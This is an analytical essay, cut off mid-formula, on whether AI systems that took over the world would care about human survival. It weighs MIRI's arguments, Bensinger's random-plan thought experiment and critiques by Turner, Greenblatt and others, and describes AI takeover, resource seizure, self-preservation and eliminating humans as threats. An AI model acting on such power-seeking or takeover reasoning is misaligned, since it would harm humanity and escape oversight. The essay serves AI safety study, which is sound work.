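# Would trained AI systems care whether humans survive?

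## What it would mean for an AI to be indifferent to human survival

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers have long asked what would happen to people if that work failed and AI systems were far more capable than any human. Some theorists expect that such systems would by default let everyone die, without malice, because they had other uses for the planet. Others reply that keeping humans alive would take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources, and that training could easily leave an AI with enough concern for people to give up that much.

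The question presupposes an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs (AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions) have gained effectively all power over what happens on Earth and beyond. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely can still ask what would follow from one.

An AI is indifferent to human survival if its goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. It is hostile if its goals count human survival as a loss, and it cares if they count human survival as a gain, however small. These terms describe how a system's goals rank outcomes and imply nothing about feelings. An AI could care about humans even if alignment failed, because it might acquire some intrinsic concern for them even though its developers didn't produce the goals they wanted. This can be called incidental care.

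An indifferent AI may still treat people well. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate with humans for as long as that got more digits calculated, and destroy them once it expected that to yield more, without any change in its goals. Good conduct by a system that still depends on people is therefore compatible with both indifference and care.

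How likely indifference seems depends a good deal on how one pictures the alternatives. If attitudes toward humans lie on a scale from strong hostility through zero to strong care, indifference is a single point, and it would be a little odd for a complicated mind to land exactly on it. But one can also picture a list of all possible goals. Indifference then goes with every goal that doesn't involve humans, which looks like most of the list. Much of the disagreement is about which picture better fits a trained AI.

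Discussions of the subject often confuse the question of whether an AI would be indifferent to human survival with the question of whether an indifferent AI would kill us if it had all the power.

### Why indifference would be lethal

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers only an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life, and that could use more resources to further its goals. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else.

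An AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner, and an earlier launch would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Although the gain is small, the AI could take it in addition to the energy from richer sources. An indifferent AI would have reason to do so whenever the biosphere held more energy than extracting it would use, since nothing in its goals would favour leaving living things alone.

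The Sun is a richer source of energy and material. An AI that surrounded it with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), or took it apart for material, would leave the Earth to freeze without needing to touch a human body. People could also cause the AI trouble, because a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which could become a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to run a monitoring system that no human could get around.

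People often argue that an indifferent AI might leave humans alive, since humans have not killed off cows. Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that horses survive today because some people enjoy having them around. In his view, cows are safe for now because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something more useful. He doesn't expect trade to protect humans either, because an AI with enough skill could rearrange their matter into better trading partners.

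*The Problem* (2025), MIRI's statement of its position, adds that an AI building self-replicating machinery at an exponential rate could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste heat and other by-products. Humans could die this way even if the AI had no interest in their bodies and no fear of rivals. MIRI compares human survival under such an AI to the survival of crabgrass at a construction site.

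Critics of MIRI's wider pessimism find this part of its argument the most convincing. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But he accepts that if the AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive, all the humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented under Soares's post that an AI would quite possibly care a little about humans, also considers the by-products of rapid industry a more likely cause of human deaths than the Dyson sphere.

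Greenblatt's "no motive" requires slightly more than indifference, because it also rules out outside incentives. An indifferent AI could still spare people if another powerful party paid it to. The argument also depends on some AI wanting to expand, and one that disliked change might build little. Greenblatt doubts this would alter the result much, because that AI's other activities could kill people as a side effect, and because any other AI that wanted fast growth would go ahead unless the rest coordinated with it or fought it.

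With those qualifications, both sides accept that indifference would be lethal, so the small sacrifice needed to spare humans does not by itself settle whether an AI would spare them. An AI that gives human survival zero weight has no reason of its own to make even a small sacrifice for it, though one that gives it a little weight might. The two sides disagree about whether AIs would care even that much. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky also say in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Greenblatt thinks that AIs misaligned enough to take over might still care a bit.

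### Intelligence, goals and power

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reason not to count on an AI clever enough to take over the world also being wise enough to value the people in it. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system with a great deal of this skill could understand why people want to live and still have no tendency to help them do so.

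Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could survive the discovery of objective moral facts, even ones that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

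Both versions concern what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal out by hand, but much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

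Instrumental convergence is the idea that most final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting its current goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Pursuing these means could make an AI dangerous to humans even if its goals had nothing to do with them. This applies even to modest goals. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then continue acquiring resources to keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification, as long as it didn't have to give up anything else it valued to do so.

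In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that AIs would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. This is a fair demand on anyone who predicts a takeover, but it bears mainly on whether AIs would be indifferent. An AI that was already indifferent would lack the values that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank, so his objection gives little reason to think people would be safe from it.

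*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalises the idea. It models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events and always maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws them at random, with every outcome equally likely to receive a high value. On several definitions of power, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power without knowing more about the agent's goals, because different goals call for different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal will want protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will want to raise the odds of the few good ones.

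Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI that has taken over is assumed to have such power, but it could use it to leave people alone. Instrumental convergence gives the AI a reason to gain power, while what happens to humans afterwards depends on its final goals. Tarsney says explicitly that he has not argued that real AIs will have random or nearly random goals.

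### Where a trained AI's goals come from

Developers do not write goals into the large language models that current AI systems run on. A model is a network with a vast number of numerical settings, which training adjusts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, divides training into two stages.

In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and training adjusts its settings so that it better predicts what comes next. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model must have learned how to do multi-digit multiplication. Marks and colleagues also give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants.

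Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers present it with dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its settings to make the responses they prefer more likely. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model gives an answer or takes a series of actions, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the training algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

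The two stages of training may well push in different directions. Human writing is full of concern for human beings, but a score for completing a task need not reward that concern. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) emphasizes the influence of the writing. It argues that a model that learns to reproduce human reasoning also learns the values implicit in that reasoning, so orthogonality does not apply to language models. This does not refute Bostrom, because he was describing which minds are possible, not which ones a given kind of training produces. It does count against treating arbitrary goals as the expected result. However, the paper's evidence is that models give ethical answers to prompts, which is a weak guide to what they would do with all the power in the world.

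MIRI emphasizes the rewards used in training. It compares a trained AI to a tiger that has been taught with a whip not to eat people. The tiger has learned to associate certain actions with certain results, but it has not come to share anyone's wish to live. It is hard to say whether a language model resembles the tiger, because the model, unlike the tiger, first learned from a large body of human writing.

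### Bits and simplicity

Because nobody sets a trained AI's goals directly, some theorists treat them as drawn from a range of possible goals and ask which are most likely. Tarsney's random draw favours no outcome over any other. A different approach favours simpler goals, which requires a measure of simplicity.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can single out one item among 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a given language. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over options, such as goals, whole minds or plans of action, in which each extra bit of description length halves an option's weight. An option of length *L* therefore has a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>.

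Under a prior that halves an option's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, a 10-bit option has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Ten bits is only slightly more than a computer typically uses to store one letter. If a goal were stored as ordinary text, adding even a few words about human welfare would leave the longer goal with a tiny fraction of the shorter one's weight.

However, longer goals can together be as probable as a shorter one if there are enough of them. It takes 1,024 20-bit goals to be as probable as one 10-bit goal, and a family of longer goals may have that many members or more. The fact that goals which include some care for humans take longer to write down therefore does not show that they are improbable as a class. That also depends on how much longer they are and how many of them there are.

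The choice of language matters at least as much. An instruction to keep humans alive is short in a language that already contains the words "human" and "alive", but it would need a very long definition of each in a language whose only basic terms are those of physics. A model that has learned to predict human writing has had to form some concept of a person, so adding the instruction might take few bits in whatever internal language the model uses. However, a concept that a system uses for prediction need not play any part in its goals.

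## The argument from plans sampled at random

A simplicity prior can apply to plans of action as well as goals. One argument for pessimism applies it to plans, to predict what a very powerful AI would do to people without first working out what the AI wants.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do all the kinds of thinking that humans can.) A plan here is a sequence of actions, including thoughts and text outputs as well as physical movements, that pushes the world toward some state that is hard to reach. The draw covers every plan that could be written in an existing formal language, such as a programming language, and weights plans by their length. All we know about the chosen plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious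 technological goal. Bensinger's example is fast-running whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. He expects that if someone pressed a button to execute the plan, it would kill all humans, with very high probability.

He gives three reasons. First, whole-brain emulation is so hard that success usually requires gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather and control as many resources as possible and eliminate potential threats. These steps are Bostrom's convergent means again, but a plan can include them without anyone desiring them. Third, humans are both a resource and a threat, much as in Soares's account of why indifference would be lethal.

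The argument depends mostly on the second reason. The first shows only that a successful plan would produce dangerous abilities, which might never be used against anyone. The third explains why a plan that grabs resources and removes threats would harm people, but only the second gives a reason to expect the plan to do those things.

Bensinger thinks the danger of advanced AI is "in the task itself", and he calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. In his view, the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, though not all. He argues that this is hard to see because humans wrote almost all the impressive plans we come across, and humans have much in common in their values and ways of thinking.

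If Bensinger is right, keeping an AI away from machinery would not help much, as he says in the discussion under his essay. An AI that only recommends plans could still recommend a lethal one, and people might carry it out themselves.

Even if a randomly sampled plan would be lethal to humans, the thought experiment supports a prediction about real AI only if machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Bensinger grants in a footnote that neither is a good approximation of a machine-learning system.

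### The lottery as a formula

Bensinger says only that length weights the plans. A simplicity prior is the usual way to make this precise. Let *L*(*p*) be the length of plan *p* in bits. The chance of drawing *p* is then

P(*p*) = 2<sup>−*L*(*p*)</sup> / *Z* if *p* succeeds, and 0 if it fails,

where *Z* is the sum of 2<sup>−*L*(*q*)</sup> over all the plans *q* that succeed. Dividing by *Z* makes the chances add up to one. One could run this lottery by drawing plans according to their length, throwing away each one that would fail, and keeping the first that would work. Statisticians call the procedure rejection sampling.

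The formula requires the total weight of all plans to be finite. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, each with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. If every string were a plan, the plans of each length would have a total weight of one, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The standard solution is to use a language in which no complete plan is the beginning of another, for instance because every plan marks its own end. The weights of all plans then add up to at most one.

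Most plans have many near-copies that differ only in details that make no difference to the result. Suppose that a family of plans has *k* bits that must be right and *n* further bits that can take any value. It has 2<sup>*n*</sup> members, each of them *k* + *n* bits long, so its total weight is

2<sup>*n*</sup> × 2<sup>−(*k* + *n*)</sup> = 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

A family of plans with 30 fixed bits has a total weight of 2<sup>−30</sup> whether it has one member or 2<sup>100</sup>. Extra variants don't increase the total, because each of them is longer and therefore has less weight.

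Robustness does lower *k*, though. If a plan would work however some detail turned out, the bits that describe that detail no longer have to be right. Lethal plans could gain a lot from this, because a plan to seize every resource and remove every opponent would probably still work despite many mistakes elsewhere.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the lethal family has 1,000 fixed bits, and that the safe family has the same 1,000 plus 20 more to specify what the plan must leave alone. Lethal plans then have 2<sup>20</sup> times as much weight, so drawing one is about a million times as likely as drawing a safe plan. Now suppose instead that the safe family has 1,000 fixed bits, because a laboratory could do the work quietly, and that the lethal family has 10 more for instructions on taking over the world. Safe plans then have 1,024 times as much weight, and the chance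 of drawing a lethal plan is just under 0.1%.

The 1,000 bits don't affect either result, because both families need them. Only the difference in bits between the families matters, and a difference of seven bits is enough to give odds of 128 to one, or a probability of slightly more than 99%. Bensinger's "very high probability" therefore depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Nobody has written out a lethal plan and a safe plan for whole-brain emulation and compared their lengths.

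### Which plans would be shorter

A safe plan need not be longer than a lethal one, because a list of actions can be harmless without a clause about human welfare. Instructions for slicing, scanning and simulating brain tissue, for example, need no such clause if none of the steps kills anyone. A plan that also involves taking over the world would need many more steps.

However, full instructions for whole-brain emulation would be very long, because they would have to include a great deal of science that nobody has done yet. Sampling that favours short plans would therefore favour any shortcut. One commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* expects the sampled plans to look like running some sketchy Python program on a computing cluster and then following its instructions. The program would create an extremely intelligent AI, which would work out the rest. The commenter agrees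 that such plans would be dangerous, but finds the argument mostly circular and doubts that reasoning about such a strange collection of plans gives good intuitions about how AI will go in practice.

Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. He still thinks the core problem is that most short plans that succeed at sufficiently hard tasks kill us, whether or not they do so by building an AI.

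He is right that an extra step doesn't make the argument circular, but it does change which bits matter. If the shortest plans work by creating an AI, a safe plan has to create one that leaves people alive, and specifying such an AI may take extra bits. That makes the case in which safety requires 20 bits look more realistic than the case in which takeover requires 10. However, the argument was supposed to avoid the subject of agents and their goals, and its conclusion now depends on a closely related question, namely what a short recipe for a very intelligent AI would produce.

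The choice of language could also reverse the result. A translator program can convert plans from one general-purpose language into another, so switching languages lengthens the shortest version of a plan by at most the length of the translator. A translator may be thousands of bits long, which is small compared with a plan of many millions of bits but large enough that the switch could reverse a difference of 10 or 20 bits. Bensinger's wording covers any formal language now in existence. People designed these languages for mathematics and computing, so an instruction to spare people would be long in them, though it might be short in a trained model's internal language.

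### Whether success is enough

Another commenter under Bensinger's essay doubted that lethal plans would dominate if the only condition is that the plan succeeds. The commenter guessed that the claim rests on lethal plans being more likely to succeed, so that more small variations on them also succeed and they are over-represented among the successes. The commenter objected that an all-out plan to take over the world might be so much more complex than a modest plan that the extra variations don't make up for it. The commenter also suspected Bensinger of assuming, without saying so, that the AI tries to maximise its chance of success, and thought that all the danger came from this assumption.

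So far each plan has either succeeded or failed. If each plan instead has some chance of success, then learning that it succeeded multiplies its weight by that chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lethal plans work with probability 0.9 and safe ones with probability 0.3. The odds then shift toward lethal plans by a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits. If takeover adds 10 bits to a plan, the odds still favor safe plans by about 341 to one.

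Now suppose that the planner strongly prefers reliable plans and weights each one by its chance of success raised to the 20th power, as if it had to pass 20 independent trials. The odds shift toward lethal plans by a factor of 3<sup>20</sup>, which is about 3.5 billion, or almost 32 bits. Lethal plans are now much more likely to be chosen, even though they are longer.

| How the planner weights plans | If safety costs 20 more bits | If takeover costs 10 more bits |
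|---|---|---|
| By length alone | Lethal, about 1 million to 1 | Safe, 1,024 to 1 |
| By length and chance of success | Lethal, about 3 million to 1 | Safe, 341 to 1 |
| By length and the 20th power of that chance | Lethal, about 3.7 quadrillion to 1 | Lethal, about 3.4 million to 1 |

With these numbers, the leading plan changes between the sixth and seventh powers. As the power rises further, length matters less, and the planner comes closer to a pure maximiser, which picks the plan most likely to succeed.

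The commenter therefore has a good case. Bensinger's second reason is that grabbing resources makes a plan more likely to succeed. But his thought experiment only requires that the plan succeed, which barely favors plans that grab resources. To get a lethal result whatever the plans' lengths, he needs a much stronger selection for success.

The commenter suggested that an AI might instead search through plans and take the first one that seems good enough. Whether that plan would be dangerous is then an empirical question about the AI's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others that would also work.

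Such a search would not always be safe. If the AI accepts any plan with at least a 0.25 chance of success, both families of plans in the invented example qualify, and the shorter, safe plans will usually come up first. If it requires a 0.5 chance, only the lethal plans qualify. Developers who use an AI for very hard and expensive projects will probably want a high chance of success. Safety then depends on whether harmless plans can reach that level, and the 0.3 figure for safe plans was only an assumption.

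### Plans do not choose themselves

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, takes the objection further in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner is replying to Zack M. Davis, who said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology, and he treats Bensinger's essay as a more detailed version of that claim. Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, such as its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He doesn't argue that advanced AI would be safe or would avoid dangerous plans.

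Turner thinks that Davis and Bensinger are wrong to call their claim instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence.

The difference affects what evidence can support each claim. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists several theorems meant to make instrumental convergence precise, including two that Turner co-wrote. Turner's theorems describe what an agent tends to do as its goals vary, given certain assumptions about how it turns goals into actions, such as that it always chooses the best policy or that it settles for any outcome above some threshold. Theorems of this kind are not direct evidence about what share of successful plans is lethal.

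Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can work. He imagines himself in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both, whatever he wants. But the layout of the hallway doesn't determine which door he takes.

In the same way, he argues, a prediction about AI needs a function that picks one plan out of all the possible ones. He thinks that people who locate the danger in the task are implicitly assuming this function:

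*f*<sub>pure-success</sub>(Plans) = the plan *p* in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*).

One could also give the AI a function with a safety constraint, which Turner assumes for the sake of argument is correct. The AI would then never pick a dangerous plan, but it would succeed less often. This loss in its chance of success is the alignment tax, which is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in the invented example. The size of the tax is a fact about the world and is separate from whether an AI would accept it, which depends on the AI.

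Some tasks are dangerous in themselves because no plan for doing them is safe. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, and he notes that Bensinger and Davis don't claim that whole-brain emulation is like this. If safe plans for a task are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses a plan. Most hard tasks presumably fall in between, so the outcome depends on both the task and how the AI chooses.

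A pure maximiser would choose a lethal plan over a safe one even if the lethal plan were only slightly more likely to succeed, say 0.900 against 0.899, because its rule for choosing plans gives no weight to human deaths. That makes it indifferent to those deaths by construction. Bensinger's lottery is similar, since it tests plans only for success, not for what happens to people. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about what an indifferent planner would do than about whether a trained AI would be indifferent.

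Turner objects to the random-sampling argument on similar grounds. The claim that most successful plans are dangerous requires a probability distribution over successful plans, and he regards any such distribution as an assumption about how AIs choose. Weighting plans by length and discarding the failures is one such assumption. An AI that was averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hated people, even if both had the same options. A commenter under Turner's post pointed out that "psychology" in this broad sense amounts to a prior over ways of behaving, and that an absolute ban on unsafe actions is a prior that gives those actions zero probability.

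Quintin Pope, another critic, made a related objection in the comments on Bensinger's essay. He argued that any method of generating plans counts as random sampling under some prior, so an argument for doom has to specify the prior and explain how it differs from the one behind human learning. Another commenter, dxu, replied that the two only need to differ, because an arbitrary inductive bias unlike ours probably wouldn't produce the same kinds of plans. Pope answered that people's inductive biases also differ, yet people aren't all deeply misaligned with one another. The dispute is then about what training does, which the thought experiment can't settle.

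### A defence from physics

A commenter under Turner's post gives the best defence of the thought experiment. They agree that the outcome depends in principle on the AI's design, but think the typical case may still explain what happens in practice.

The example is two equal containers of gas with an open sliding door between them. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. With 10,000 particles, a 55% share would already be ten standard deviations from an even split. This rarity is a good first explanation of why a person who closes the door will fail to trap that many on one side. A device could in principle track each particle and open and shut the door fast enough to let particles through in only one direction, but nobody would say that this possibility spoils the explanation.

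The commenter suggests that AI might be similar. Perhaps almost every random Python program of some great length that led to mind uploading would also kill humanity, and perhaps this is roughly why a real AI would do so. The commenter doesn't assert that this explanation is correct, but argues that rebutting it takes more than showing that a better distribution is possible.

Turner replied that, whatever is true of programs, people shouldn't blame the space of programs rather than the way they generate distributions over it. The commenter thought blaming the space might be fair if everyone understood it to come with some simple prior, and added that the discussion had left open whether the analogy holds.

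The analogy shows that Turner's logical point can't reassure anyone by itself. But the gas explanation works because collisions mix the particles, so a uniform distribution predicts what an ordinary person at the door will find. We have no equally well-established reason to think that AI developers end up with plans sampled at random, weighted by length. Developers are trying to do what the device at the door does, by favouring some kinds of behaviour over others, though they may do it badly.

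Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about outcomes in an exchange with Aryeh Englander that Bensinger quotes. He says that the more fallible all arguments about the future seem, the more one should expect the future Solar System to be in a random configuration, and almost no such configuration contains humans. Englander replies that some of the uncertainty is about whether this is the right way to think about the problem. If other models of AI might be right, and most of them imply a lower risk, then taking them seriously should lower the estimate of risk. Yudkowsky does not accept that one can gain a chance of success by adding up other people's optimistic models. Still, being unsure what an AI will do is not the same as thinking that every arrangement of atoms is equally likely, just as someone can be very unsure about a building project and still be confident that it won't produce a random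 pile of bricks.

Turner does not reject a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success might by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, in large part because unsafe plans are so common. This keeps much of Bensinger's worry and makes the assumption about AI explicit. Some would support the conjecture by arguing that companies are more likely to deploy AIs that maximise success because they are more profitable. Turner replies that this is an argument about economic competition, which again requires reasoning about AI psychology.

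Bensinger's position is closer to this than his remarks about the task suggest. He writes that a safe AI would need mental machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans, so that it is far less dangerous but still powerful enough to do something that saves the world. He and Turner agree that the distribution of plans could be different, but Bensinger doubts that present methods would change it in the right way.

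### Changing the odds

Commenters under Bensinger's essay suggested two practical ways of changing the distribution of plans. One is to ask an AI that predicts human behaviour how a human would carry out the task, and then follow that plan. The plans people would come up with are very different from the full set of plans that would work, and few human plans begin with killing everyone.

Bensinger partly answers this in his essay. He is unsure whether systems trained to imitate humans could achieve something like whole-brain emulation. If they could, he expects most of them to be complex, alien optimisers that happen to be good at imitation, because a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

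Even if the imitation is good, selecting plans for success can favor lethal ones. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of an AI's plans is lethal, but that a lethal plan works 90% of the time and a harmless one works once in a million attempts, because the task is far beyond what humans know how to do. Someone who keeps only the plans that work will end up with about 900 lethal plans for every harmless one. These numbers are invented too, and extreme, but they show that strong selection for success can leave mostly lethal plans even when very few were lethal at the start. The danger is smaller for tasks that harmless plans can achieve reasonably often.

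The other suggestion is that plans can be reviewed before anyone carries them out. A commenter observed that people have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone, and that the builders of the most destructive weapon in history first checked that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The commenter wouldn't expect a mixed group of humans and slightly superhuman AIs, working with the usual scientific checks, to be much more dangerous than human science. Bensinger thinks those past plans were weak or came from human brains, so their record is limited evidence about strong plans from other sources.

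Reviewers can check a plan regardless of who wrote it, as long as they can understand it. In the formula, a check that rejects 99.9% of lethal plans and no safe ones shifts the odds about 10 bits towards safety. If lethal plans started with an advantage of 20 bits, the check would have to miss no more than about one in a million of them to make the odds even. Human reviewers might manage that for a laboratory protocol, but they would find it much harder for a plan that relies on science they have never seen, or that requires them to run a program and follow its instructions.

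### Plans that take over and spare people

A plan could also involve taking over the world but keeping people alive. The commenter who called Bensinger's argument circular expected the sampled plans to lead to takeover but not necessarily to everyone's death. The commenter based this partly on ideas about trade and common-sense morality, but thought nobody should depend on those ideas.

Suppose the invented example also includes takeover plans that spare people, and that these need 20 more bits than a lethal takeover, to describe people and what keeps them alive. Sparing people would barely lower the chance of success for an AI with all the power, so let it fall from 0.90 to 0.89. Even when the chance of success is raised to the 20th power, this difference favours the lethal plan by a factor of only 1.25. The extra 20 bits favour it by a factor of about a million.

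Selection for success thus gives a fairly good reason to expect a takeover, but a much weaker one to expect that everyone would then die. With these numbers, nearly all of the prediction that everyone dies comes from the length penalty. Under that penalty, an instruction to spare people is an extra that the planner must spell out in full and has no other reason to include. An AI with some incidental care for people would have another reason, and could accept a 0.89 chance of success where a pure maximiser would choose 0.90.

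## The argument from counting possible minds and goals

A second argument for pessimism is that many different minds would do well in training and few of them value humans, so the one that developers end up with probably won't. This is a counting argument, which infers that a trained AI will probably lack some feature because most of the possible minds or goals that fit the training lack it. Bensinger's lottery is over the plans an AI might choose, and it assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans. If the counting argument works, it gives a reason to expect that indifference.

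### From a map of minds to a painted barn

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. A region around the dot contains smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, and a region around that contains everything those people might grow into. The rest of the map includes AIs far stranger than any of these, and he writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

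Yudkowsky then considers only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify, of which there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or confirm a claim that at least one does. His main lesson is that people should resist generalising about all minds.

The range of possible minds and goals is a good argument against the view that every intelligent mind must value people, and an equally good one against the view that none would. But we can't use the proportion of possible minds that value people to estimate how likely an AI is to do so unless we know how AI developers search through the possibilities.

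Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes a narrower claim, about minds produced by training. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review* (2026), is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In the book's online resources, they explain that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have many such preferences, which together happen to lead it to paint the barn red. They describe the friendliness of current chatbots as a similar balance of forces, which could become quite different once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

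Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, yet most people don't try to donate sperm or eggs. Soares makes the same comparison, using ice cream and birth control as examples, in a late 2025 interview with the podcast host Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He expects AIs to want things that are related to, but not precisely, what they were trained on, and he thinks many of these drives will be only distantly connected to being helpful. Mounk objected that human misalignment has been limited, since people eat too much ice cream but the species is thriving. Soares replied that the drift includes things people like about themselves, such as preferring an evening with friends to donating sperm. An AI could likewise approve of its own drift away from helpfulness.

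This argument differs from the one about the map. Each of the barn-painter's goals helped to get the barn painted, so they are not a random selection from all possible goals. Some, like the wish for approving looks, are about people. When Mounk asked what an AI's equivalent of ice cream might be, Soares suggested something like lobotomised human puppets that the AI prefers to real people, though he expects the truth to be stranger. An AI that wanted such puppets would be very dangerous, but it would be a little odd to call its goals unrelated to humans. The book's argument therefore better supports the prediction that an AI would not want what we want than the prediction that its goals would have nothing to do with us.

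*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who has written at length on AI risk, doubts in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI minds would be so alien, because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. He adds that strangeness may matter less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If a tangle of strange drives produces today's fairly good behaviour, he finds it plausible that a similar tangle could do so in more powerful systems. Image classifiers, for instance, seem to recognise objects in a somewhat inhuman way and still mostly get them right.

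### Putting a number on friendliness

In 2023 Soares held a written dialogue with Ronny Fernandez, who had become less pessimistic after talking to Quintin Pope. Someone had suggested that Fernandez might be able to explain to Soares why Pope and Nora Belrose, another optimist, think AI will be easy to control. They spent much of the dialogue discussing alignment by default, in which ordinary training produces an AI with good values without anyone trying to make that happen.

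Fernandez said he used to put the odds of this at about 2<sup>−10,000</sup> to 1. As Soares understood him, he reasoned that writing down human values takes about 10,000 bits. If someone generates a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance that 10,000 particular bits all come out right is 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>3,010</sup>. Fernandez still thought he could defend such a figure for a search over Python programs, but he was less sure about machine learning.

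Soares thinks the figure is wrong even as a rough model, because it measures human values from scratch. A trained AI is not a random program. It is one that fits an enormous amount of training data, much of which is about people, and what matters is how many more bits it takes to specify human values once we have that data. Under a simplicity prior, the chance that a program which fits the data also has human values is roughly

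2<sup>−(*L*(*D*, *V*) − *L*(*D*))</sup>,

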